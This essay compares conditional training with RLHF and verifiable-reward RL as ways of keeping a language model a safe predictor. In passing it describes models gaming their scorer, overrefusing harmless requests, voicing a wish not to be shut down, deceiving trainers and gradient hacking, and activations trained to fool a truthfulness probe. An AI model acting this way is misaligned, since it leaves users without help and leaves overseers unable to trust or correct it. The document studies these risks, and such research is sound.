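### Does it exploit the scorer less?

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks uses pictures of cats to illustrate why a predictor might be safer. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator asked for a picture captioned "cat" produces an ordinary cat, because it samples from images like those it learned from. Similarly, if nobody in a set of human demonstrations knocks over a vase, a model that imitates the high-scoring demonstrations will rarely knock one over, even if the scoring function ignores vases.

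With an ideal model, conditioning on a modest threshold limits how much the classifier's errors can distort the output. Korbak and his co-authors labelled about 5 percent of sentences "good" in the toxicity experiment, so the label could make a sentence at most 20 times as likely, however badly the classifier misjudged it. A stricter label gives less protection. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher who favoured conditioning, conceded that it still exploits the people who rate the text, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. He thought the danger came from the behaviour that gets the very highest scores, whichever method finds it.

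So the protection comes mostly from asking for less reward. A developer can also do that with RLHF, though without the same cap on any single text.

### Variety and mode collapse

Steiner argued in December 2022 that conditioning was better than RLHF for the language models of the time, mainly because it preserves variety. He described RLHF as training something like an agent that steers through a world of text towards the continuations it favours. Such an agent has reason to remove any variation that might lower its reward. A conditional model is trained to reproduce highly rated text with all its variety. This helps a writer who wants to choose among several drafts, or a developer who wants an autocomplete tool to offer different suggestions.

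He acknowledged that the model has to learn what text looks like at every rating, which is harder than learning to write one kind of good reply, and that models usually do worse on harder problems. He also doubted that variety would matter as much for systems that act in the world. For those systems, he expected progress to come from feedback on how a model generalizes, which fits RLHF better than conditioning.

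The best-known example of lost variety is poor evidence against RLHF. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave nearly the same answer every time, a failure called mode collapse, and strongly favored 97 when asked for a random number. OpenAI had made this model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated text, a method it called FeedME, though many people blamed RLHF. A commenter raised this with Steiner and suspected that too much fine-tuning of any kind could cause mode collapse. Steiner replied that imitating a model's own best-rated outputs might amount to a reinforcement learning step. He also admitted that he had never seen anyone check a reward-conditioned model for mode collapse. Korbak and his co-authors later found some loss of vocabulary in their conditional models.

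Hubinger and colleagues regard mode collapse as a warning that RLHF models differ from the ideal Bayesian update, perhaps in other ways too. But they also suggest mode collapse could be good for safety. A pretrained model spreads its probability widely enough to write things no human would write, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to predict careful humans.

### What a loss of calibration would mean

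A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives a 70 percent chance are correct. Next-token prediction encourages calibration because it trains a model to match the frequencies in its data. Some defenders of conditioning therefore treat calibration as a sign that a model is still a predictor.

The sign can be misleading. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 two-option questions, giving one option a 70 percent chance each time. The developer samples an answer to each question and labels the correct ones "good".

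| Sampled answer | Times sampled | Times correct |
|---|---|---|
| The option with a 70% chance | 700 | 490 |
| The option with a 30% chance | 300 | 90 |

Of the 580 answers labelled "good", 490 give the likelier option. A conditional model that predicts the labelled text perfectly will therefore give that option 84 percent of the time when asked for a "good" answer. Because that option is right only 70 percent of the time, the model is overconfident about the questions.

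RLHF with a reward of 1 for a correct answer has a similar effect. The ideal model under this reward gives the more likely option 78 percent of the time with $\beta=1$ and 92 percent with $\beta=0.25$. Conditioning on success would itself make calibration worse, so poorer calibration after either kind of training doesn't show that the predictor has become an agent. A better check would compare the model's probabilities with the distribution it was supposed to learn.

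### Can anyone read the condition?

A predictor is easier to reason about if the developer knows what it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewarding helpfulness could teach a model to predict a very helpful AI, an AI pretending to be helpful, or text that someone would call helpful, all of which could earn the same reward.

A "good" label is ambiguous in the same way. The developer knows how the scorer assigned it, but the model has to infer what the labelled sentences have in common. They might come from considerate authors or well-moderated websites, or contain insults that the classifier missed. These interpretations lead to different behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, as the attacks with lists of email addresses showed.

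Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to make RLHF's condition more readable too. The developer asks people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property and uses the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text. Conditional training therefore has only a modest advantage in readability.

One critic of careful conditioning argued that it helps only if developers understand the condition. If they try prompts until the results look better, they don't understand most of the selection, and their position is much the same as with reinforcement learning.

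### How far does human text anchor the model?

Korbak, Bowman and Perez limited their third argument to prompts close to the pretraining data. This matters because the most valuable requests tend to be unusual. A request for ordinary customer support keeps the model close to familiar text, but a request to solve a scientific problem that no one has solved does not.

Even an accurate predictor can be dangerous. As AI systems become better reasoners than people, excellent reasoning becomes evidence that an AI wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a request for better reasoning will lead the model to predict what an AI would write, possibly a malicious one. They propose conditions that make a human author more likely, but accept that this limits the model to work that some group of humans could conceivably do.

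Conditional training's advantage over RLHF is also uncertain. Some commenters feared that RLHF distorts a model's whole picture of the world. If training makes every conversation more polite, the model must also adjust its expectations about whatever usually goes with politeness, and nobody knows how far the changes will spread. Conditional training makes the same kind of adjustment, but it imitates existing polite text and its surrounding context, whereas RLHF may move the model towards a kind of text that nobody has written. The discussion didn't settle how much this matters for catastrophic risk, and no one in it had direct evidence.

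### Influence over its own training data

Korbak and colleagues' fourth argument is true of their pretraining experiments, which used a fixed dataset. A fixed dataset prevents gradual drift and also removes the most direct route to gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately chooses its outputs to influence whether and how training changes it.

Many of the methods that compared best with PPO give up this protection. Quark, SteerLM 2.0 and the robot-training method RECAP all repeatedly train a model on its own new outputs. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks expects the safety advantages to weaken under such training. After enough rounds, breaking vases, cheating on the score or deceiving people could become both common in the data and highly rated, and the model would then predict them as normal behavior.

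Marks thought the change might be slow enough to catch. A model that finds a deceptive strategy by chance has only a few examples of it at first, so it should use the strategy hesitantly, and people could mark those attempts as bad before they become common. He warned that this might fail if good and bad behaviour differ very little, because the model could then switch from one to the other quickly. A model that imitates people less accurately will explore more and may improve faster, but it will also try more things that no person would do.

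### A simple and short-sighted objective

Hubinger and colleagues give the fullest defence of the fifth argument. A model that predicts text well already needs a detailed understanding of the world. Given that understanding, the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra to specify, much less than the goal of satisfying human preferences, which also requires the model to represent what people want, or at least where to find out. Hubinger and colleagues argue that deception is more likely when the intended goal is complicated, since training may then more easily produce a deceptive model with some simple long-term goal.

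Pretraining also makes deception less useful. The loss depends on how well the model predicts each token and does not directly reward it for influencing later events. Knowing that it is an AI in training barely helps a model predict most web text, and a model that doesn't know this has no reason to deceive its trainers.

Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise several difficulties. People plan far ahead, so a model that predicts them well must have the capacity for long-term planning, and later training could redirect that capacity to another use. The model must also learn how its data was produced, including which websites the text came from and how it was filtered. They recommend keeping the collection and filtering as simple as possible, so that training can still easily produce an honest predictor.

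Quality labels reintroduce some of the complexity of human preferences, because a model that predicts them must learn what the scorer rates highly, and a good scorer reflects much of what people prefer. But the model learns these preferences only as one more fact to predict, and its objective stays short-sighted with or without the labels.

### What does a model lose when it stops predicting the web?

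Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, doubted there was a special safety property to preserve. After supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts what human demonstrators would write in a laboratory. Christiano asked why this should be less safe than predicting internet text and said the worry felt to him like "magical thinking". He thought some clever conditions on web text, such as asking which action would lead to a given result, were far less safe than imitating demonstrators.

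He did agree that RLHF can teach a model to produce whatever people rate highly, including text that manipulates them, and that the model may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward that no demonstrator would choose. Imitation avoids these problems. But he took the critics to be making a stronger claim, that RLHF makes deception more likely in general, and he had not seen a clear argument for that.

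The commenter who disagreed with Steiner asked why one training algorithm should produce agents and another should not. Pretraining, conditional training and PPO all adjust a network that assigns probabilities to the next token. Pretraining teaches the network to imitate people who write on the internet, and those people have goals, so on this view pretraining is as much a way of producing an agent as PPO is.

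Marks applied the same reasoning to labels. A pretrained model's best answers tend to come when it happens to imitate a capable and purposeful character, so using a "good" label to select those answers should bring out that character about as much as reinforcement learning does.

An experiment at Anthropic gave this some support. Models trained with RLHF often expressed a wish not to be shut down, but the researchers found much the same behaviour in large pretrained models without RLHF. A plausible explanation is that larger models imitate people more realistically, and people don't want to be shut down. The finding counts against the view, which some people held, that this behaviour was a sign of RLHF creating dangerous goals.

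The best reply to Christiano separates a model that has harmful goals from one that predicts a character with harmful goals. One commenter imagined a developer who uses a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activations, and rewards the model whenever the probe registers truthfulness. Training can then change the activations so that the probe registers truthfulness even when the model isn't truthful. A second model learns only to imitate the first one's text. It gives the same answers, but its training hasn't pushed its activations to mislead the probe, so researchers should find it easier to inspect. Conditional training keeps this advantage because a "good" label is only another part of the input.

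This is a reason to prefer a predictor, but a limited one. Ordinary RLHF scores a model's text, not its activations, so it does not directly apply the pressure in that example. A harmful plan also does the same damage whether the model "wants" it or has accurately predicted someone who does. The benefit is a better chance of noticing the problem before anyone acts on the plan.

### Could RLHF be a form of conditioning anyway?

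If the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is right, RLHF also leaves the model a predictor, and conditional training loses its main advantage. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail.

RLHF could turn a predictor into an agent in two ways. In the first, the result depends heavily on where training starts. A pretrained model rewarded for helpfulness begins by predicting a very helpful agent. Earning the reward doesn't require most of the model's information about that agent, so training removes the predictive part and leaves only the part that pursues goals. In the second, training tends to find the simplest model that earns the reward, wherever it starts. With prompting, the condition is in the prompt, but after RLHF the model has to store it in its weights. If the condition is complicated, storing it may take more space than storing an agent that has a simple goal and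 works out how to earn reward.

They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the result of training depends heavily on the starting model, which is a predictor. Mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF or adding a KL penalty should also help, because the model then still needs its general ability to predict. Conditional training during pretraining already has this protection, since the model must keep predicting text with either label.

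In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's over-optimization experiments, a larger language model mostly started with better answers and did not gain much more from optimization than a smaller one. This fits the hypothesis, since we would expect it if RLHF selects from what pretraining already provides, though Hubinger and colleagues admit that other explanations might predict it too.

They are also unsure which kinds of fine-tuning count as conditioning, and they don't simply divide the methods into supervised learning and reinforcement learning. They expect supervised fine-tuning to be safe if the new data resemble the pretraining data. They see little difference between FeedME and a direct reinforcement learning update, because FeedME trains on text selected for its score. A decision transformer also uses supervised learning, but they think it may not be as safe as a predictor if its data look very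 different from ordinary text.

By this standard, the case that the model remains a predictor is strongest when labels are added during pretraining, because the text is still web text and only the labels are new. The case is much weaker for Quark, which also uses labels but trains the model on its own scored output.

### Reinforcement learning can move a model less

One way to check whether training preserves a predictor is to measure how much it changes the model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and reported a result that is awkward for supporters of supervised methods.

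They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They ran dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested the language models on older abilities such as common-sense reasoning, factual knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning left these nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

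The KL divergence between the starting model and the new one, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image-recognition experiment.

The image experiment shows why the methods differ. A small network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Supervised training pulled the network towards an arbitrary choice among the correct answers, while reinforcement learning strengthened the correct answers it already tended to give. When the researchers instead chose supervised labels as close as possible to the answers the network already tended to give, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

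This has a close connection with conditioning. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 30 percent of the time and by an unfamiliar one 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. Measured in the direction that RLHF's penalty uses, these are the distances to three models that always succeed:

| New model | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
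| Starting model conditioned on success | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Imitates a textbook with the familiar method | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Imitates a textbook with the unfamiliar method | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

The target of ideal conditional training on a model's own attempts is the original model's distribution of answers, restricted to the successful ones. No model that always succeeds can be closer to the original. Conditional training on other people's answers has a different target and may move the model much further from the original.

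These findings undermine the claim that supervised training preserves a model and reinforcement learning disrupts it. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model stayed close to its starting point when it trained on its own samples, even if the algorithm reinforced correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. The source of the data mattered more than the type of algorithm. A developer who uses conditional training to fine-tune a model therefore has to trade some of one benefit for another, because fresh samples from the model keep it close to its starting point, while a fixed dataset stops it from influencing its own training.

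The evidence is limited because Shenfeld and colleagues did not test a method that uses quality labels, and their language model had already been through instruction training, so it did not start as a pure predictor. A model could also move only slightly in KL divergence and still learn to deceive in rare situations. The results do not count against using labels in pretraining, where there is no earlier model to forget anything.

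### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats even models that have gone through reinforcement learning as predictors of a kind. It proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users mostly interact with the Assistant rather than with the model simulating it. The paper credits earlier writers, including Hubinger and colleagues, with the basic idea.

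The account explains how some kinds of training generalize. Under it, the effect of each training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. A character who secretly puts security flaws into code is probably malicious, so training on such code can make the Assistant hostile elsewhere. If the prompt asked for the flaws, the same answer suggests only that the character follows instructions, which is why inoculation prompting works.

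Other evidence comes from inside the models. Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity controlling emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Other researchers found that a direction in models' activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters was already present before post-training. In a behavioral test, Claude Opus 4 received the beginning of a thought about hiding a secret goal and continued it with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a cliché of writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

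Marks and colleagues also discuss cases that are hard for their theory to explain, such as strange errors and meaningless strings of characters that make models obey harmful requests. They suggest that the model is still portraying the Assistant, but badly. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since almost any odd behaviour could count as a bad portrayal. They also warn that current tools may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than features that later training created.

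Two other papers broadly support the idea that characters survive later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes directions associated with character traits from early versions of the open model OLMo-3. These directions still changed the finished model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how strongly a persona's attributes, such as gender, affect a model's answers. Later training usually did not reverse these effects, but it changed their sizes unevenly. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of 171 effects but weakened those of gender on all three tasks, so training does more than strengthen or weaken a character as a whole.

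If the persona account is mostly right, developers have less reason to avoid RLHF to keep the model a predictor, but they would still need to worry about which character they get. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people, and that the Assistant may inherit values nobody intended. Conditioning on a "good" label could assemble a character in much the same way.

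Marks and colleagues don't claim that the account is complete, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains or how this will change as training changes. At one extreme, the language model could have aims of its own and play the Assistant only when that serves them. At the other, it could have no aims and run the character the way an operating system runs a program.

### The experiment that would help

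The disagreement leads to different predictions about models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. A research team could test these predictions by fine-tuning three copies of one pretrained model, using the same frozen reward model for each. One copy would learn from a fixed set of labelled replies, another from labelled samples of its own writing, and the third by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The team would compare the copies at the same average reward and, as far as possible, at the same distance from the pretrained model.

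The tests should include unintended ways to earn a high score. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks suggests a simulated gardener that can put a bucket on its head instead of watering the tomatoes, and the Atari game Qbert, which has a bug that gives unlimited points. He wanted to know whether a model starts using such tricks suddenly or gradually. The team could also check how well each copy still predicts ordinary text, and whether it seeks money or resists shutdown more than people do in the same situation.

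| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| The two copies with labels behave alike, and the RL copy differs | Steiner's, that the training method matters |
| The copy with fixed data differs from the other two | Hubinger and colleagues', that the source of the data matters |
| All three behave alike | Christiano's, that avoiding RL preserves no special property |

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. NVIDIA's researchers trained SteerLM and PPO models from the same base model but compared only the quality of their answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far models moved but did not use labels. Even the full experiment would leave some doubt, because a deceptive model could behave well on every test. Researchers would also have to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activations.

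## Why did frontier developers use reinforcement learning instead?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, chose a training method without waiting for an experiment like that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe using reinforcement learning in their documents from 2025 and 2026. Google also lists a form of conditional training, so the question is why it never became any developer's main method.

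### What developers do now

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason in a long chain of thought before answering. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model describes hired workers who select preferred outputs and has a section on reward hacking in the company's RL environments.

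Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preference data, and says the reinforcement learning draws on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google's later summary of Gemini's training (2026) lists the same three kinds of data.

None of these documents has enough detail to repeat the training, but Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide it in *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon. They start from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion weights. They fine-tune it on 9 million examples and then train it in seven stages of reinforcement learning, measuring each stage on the skills it targets.

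| RL stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA, difficult science questions | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | IFBench, exact constraints on a reply | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General tool use | Tau2-Retail, simulated customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding with tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 38.8 | 40.2 |
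| Web search | BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

RLHF is now the last of several stages. Chang and colleagues start with the rewards that are hardest to cheat, such as checks on mathematical answers, and leave the preference judge until the end so that the model has less time to learn to exploit it. This ordering is a different way to address faulty rewards, the problem that made conditional training attractive. They did not test conditional training, so the table doesn't show whether it would have done as well at any stage.

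### Where conditioning survived

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists "conditional pre-training" as a safety measure, along with data filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The card doesn't explain what the model is conditioned on, but it may be toxicity, as with the control tokens in PaLM 2. Either way, Google uses the technique alongside RLHF, roughly as Korbak and colleagues intended.

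Other models take conditions in the prompt that resemble control tokens. Developers using the two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025 can write "Reasoning: low", "medium" or "high" in the system prompt, and a higher setting makes the chain of thought longer on average (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*). OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high risk. The model also applies tighter limits when it is told, or the system predicts, that a user is under 18.

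These settings change what the model should do next, as the risk level does in the experiments of Liu, Wu and colleagues, so they are less like a "good" label than they look. A developer can train them with reinforcement learning by rewarding different behaviour under each setting. Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic uses in training Claude, also changes the prompt and keeps the reward.

No developer appears to have published its reasons for not using conditional training as its main method, so the explanations below are inferences. Developers first chose RLHF in 2022 and 2023, then expanded their use of reinforcement learning when they began training models to reason. A good explanation of the second decision may not apply to the first.

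### RLHF was already working

OpenAI published InstructGPT in early 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Korbak and colleagues' paper on pretraining with human preferences came out the following month, so a developer who read it was comparing a research result with RLHF, the training method behind the fastest-growing consumer application on record.

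The laboratory result also came from models with only 124 million weights and mostly simple scorers, and there was no published comparison to RLHF. A reader asked what would happen with billions of weights, and the team said it wasn't sure. The models had kept improving with more labelled text, which the team took as weak evidence that the method would also work at larger sizes.

Korbak, Bowman and Perez also conceded that, for building an assistant like ChatGPT, pretraining with preferences was unlikely to match RLHF's sample efficiency, meaning how much a model improves per piece of feedback. A likely reason is that most web text is nothing like a conversation with an assistant. The model therefore learns mostly from labels on text such as forum posts, whereas in RLHF it learns from ratings of answers to users' requests. Korbak and his colleagues hoped that labels in pretraining would reduce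 the amount of RLHF needed afterwards.

People disagreed at the time about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, thought that imitation worked nearly as well commercially and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues. Others credited RLHF with most of the success. They argued that it is more flexible because it is hard to write demonstrations of everything a chatbot should avoid saying.

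OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated text and text-davinci-003 with PPO. Christiano judged the difference between the two models real but modest. Their pretraining data may also have differed, which could account for some of that difference.

If Christiano was right, training with labels might also have produced a good chatbot, and RLHF prevailed partly because OpenAI had already built the software and hired the raters. Companies often keep a method for reasons like these, whether or not it is better.

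Thin evidence does not fully explain why frontier developers chose reinforcement learning. Google put control tokens into PaLM 2 within months of the paper, so the small scale of the experiments did not deter Google, which could run its own. NVIDIA later compared SteerLM with PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model and found that they performed about equally well. That answered the objection about scale for fine-tuning, but frontier developers still did not switch.

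### The price of relabelling a corpus

Labelling a pretraining corpus means running a scorer over all of it. By the usual rule of thumb, a network performs about 2 operations per weight to read a token and about 6 to train on it. For a scorer with $N_s$ weights and a language model with $N$ weights, scoring the corpus once therefore adds

$$\frac{2N_s}{6N}=\frac{N_s}{3N}$$

to the cost of pretraining. A scorer one tenth the size of the model adds about 3 percent, and one of equal size adds 33 percent. One reader of Korbak and colleagues' work put the cost at about 10 percent if the developer used its previous model as the scorer.

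The number of judgments is still very large. Anthropic reports having more than 10 trillion tokens of text data. At 25 tokens per sentence, that is over 400 billion sentences to score, while the PPO run in NVIDIA's comparison scored about 8,000 replies. Korbak accepted that his method needs many more calls to the reward model, but replied that each call takes little compute if the reward model is small and fast, and that a developer can reuse the labels in any number of training runs. RLHF has to score new samples in each run.

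Reuse only helps while the developer still wants the same labels, and developers often change their minds. For example, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* says that the Gemini 2.0 models were much safer than their predecessors but refused many harmless requests, so the team worked on reducing refusals in version 2.5. Part of the feedback in that version's reinforcement learning came from critics, automated graders that follow a written rubric. Critics need no new human data, and the team can revise the rubric offline.

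In automated attacks, 6.6 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses failed on helpfulness, down from 8.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while violations of the policy on dangerous content rose from 25.2 to 26.9 percent. Developers can expect to adjust this balance between helpfulness and safety many times.

If the labels are added in pretraining, a developer who adopts a new criterion has to score the corpus again and retrain the model, either from scratch or in a long extra run like those in Korbak and colleagues' late-label experiments. The developer could avoid some of this work by labeling helpfulness and toxicity separately from the start, as in SteerLM, which would let the operator change the balance between them without retraining. The developer could also refine the scorer on fine-tuning runs, which take less compute, and label the corpus only when the scorer is satisfactory.

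Cost plausibly explains why labels remained a supplement in pretraining. It explains little about fine-tuning, where SteerLM labelled a few hundred thousand conversations and its developers could relabel them in a fraction of the time. Even in pretraining, the cost can't be prohibitive, since Google lists the technique among the measures it uses.

### Learning from fresh samples

On-policy training corrects a model's current mistakes. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit by comparing models trained on a fixed set of preference pairs with models trained on fresh pairs judged by a reward model. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the models trained on fresh pairs generally wrote better replies.

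The gap remained with better fixed data, larger networks, or a loss function that does not contrast good replies with bad ones. The last of these results is relevant to conditional training, which doesn't contrast replies either. Offline training also made models better at telling which of two replies people would prefer, but their own replies remained worse than those of models trained online.

The advantage of learning from fresh samples can be small in practice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same preference data. PPO, which uses fresh samples, beat DPO by up to 2.5 percent in mathematics and 1.2 percent in general tasks. Better preference data improved some results by up to 8 percent. To a company deciding where to spend money, the data would have looked more important than the algorithm.

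The experiments with Quark and SteerLM are consistent with this. Fresh samples helped Quark a great deal but made little difference to SteerLM, which had better fixed data.

Quark used control tokens and did about as well as PPO when it trained on fresh samples. The case for sampling from the current model is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular way of learning from the samples. A developer could have repeatedly sampled from the current model, scored the samples, and trained on them with control tokens.

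Physical Intelligence used something like conditional training for its robots, partly because its model's action probabilities are hard to compute. Language-model developers never had this problem, because a language model already outputs the probability of every token. Switching to training with labels also wouldn't have given them the safety benefit of a fixed dataset, because the model's own text would still have shaped its training.

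### Tasks that a program can check

The case against training on a fixed corpus became much stronger when developers started to train models on long problems. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
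3. The training algorithm makes the attempts that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
4. The updated model writes new attempts, and the loop continues.

GRPO, a common choice of algorithm, scores attempt $i$ by how far its reward $r_i$ lies above the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

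If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chang and colleagues therefore remove the problems that their model always solves and, in most stages, those it never solves.

The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, with no fine-tuning on examples of reasoning in between. It received rewards only for correct answers and for following the required format. During training, its accuracy on single attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, and it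 began to check and revise its own work.

Conditional training on web text probably could not have taught models to work through long problems or use tools. The web has many correct solutions, but people usually publish the finished argument and leave out the false starts, so a "correct" label would pick out polished proofs. A model may need several thousand tokens of trial and error to reach an answer, and web text contains few examples of that process. It contains even fewer examples of someone using a command line for an afternoon.

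Suitable text now exists because reasoning models have written it. Chang and colleagues built their supervised training set entirely from public datasets, several of which contain reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. After supervised training on this mixture alone, their model scored 90.8 percent on the 2025 AIME problems. The reasoning stage of reinforcement learning that followed lowered this score to 88.0 percent but raised the score on science questions.

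DeepSeek similarly reported that a 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6 percent of AIME problems after supervised training on R1's output, but only 47.0 percent when trained with reinforcement learning instead.

A developer with access to a stronger model's reasoning can achieve a lot with supervised learning, and probably with conditional training on labels too. Frontier developers have no stronger model to copy, so they must find good solutions by having their own models attempt problems.

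### Does RLVR add anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubted that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RLVR models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts, often hundreds.

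A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both results can be true. The base model solves the first problem 20 percent of the time and the second 1 percent of the time. RLVR raises the success rate on the first to 90 percent, but the model stops using the unusual approach that the second requires.

| Model | Solved in one attempt, on average | Solved within 256 attempts, on average |
|---|---|---|
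| Base model | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. By contrast, training on a stronger model's reasoning added new solutions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) question the test in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They point out that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts that another model judged to have sound reasoning, the RLVR model stayed ahead. This result depends on how well the judging model can spot a faulty step.

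Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. Both replies suggest that Yue and colleagues' conclusion is too strong as a general rule, though it may hold for many ordinary training runs.

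If RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, as one side of the dispute claims, it does what ideal conditioning on "correct" would do with the model's own attempts, and labels could in principle replace the reinforcement learning algorithm. If the replies are right, the gains build up over many rounds in which each model learns from what the last one discovered, and this loop is necessary whatever update it uses. A fixed set of labelled human text doesn't look like a good substitute on either view.

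Developers adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for reasoning models only after 2022, so it can't explain why they preferred RLHF that year. Its adoption did make replacing reinforcement learning less pressing for them, because even a developer who used labels instead of RLHF for conversation would by then have needed RL software for mathematics and code.

### Simpler ways to do the same job

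Conditional training also competed with methods that need no label when the model is used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filter their pretraining data, which leaves no "bad" mode for a user to find. OpenAI also credits part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. It does not describe the changes, but pretraining is also the stage where Korbak and colleagues wanted to use labels.

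Filtering is not a complete replacement, because in *Safety Pretraining* it made a model more willing to help with harmful requests. But developers can correct that by training the model on refusals during fine-tuning, a stage they need anyway.

DPO let small teams avoid PPO at about the time when conditional training might have become popular with them. Many open researchers who would otherwise have used conditional training probably used DPO instead. This does little to explain why the largest companies kept using reinforcement learning, because DPO was an alternative to that too.

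### A safety benefit that was hard to see

A company might accept extra cost or a slightly worse product for a large gain in safety. Conditional training's supporters could not show such a gain, and prominent researchers such as Christiano doubted that it existed. He expected people to use web-text prediction if it worked well, and otherwise to ignore it unless someone gave them a good reason to use it.

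Later evidence from Google DeepMind did not supply one. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals, 50,000 anonymised user prompts and a coding task on which a model could cheat by tampering with how its speed was measured.

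The two versions scored about the same throughout. For these models, reinforcement learning seems to have added little safety and done little visible damage. A developer with such results would have no obvious reason to replace reinforcement learning.

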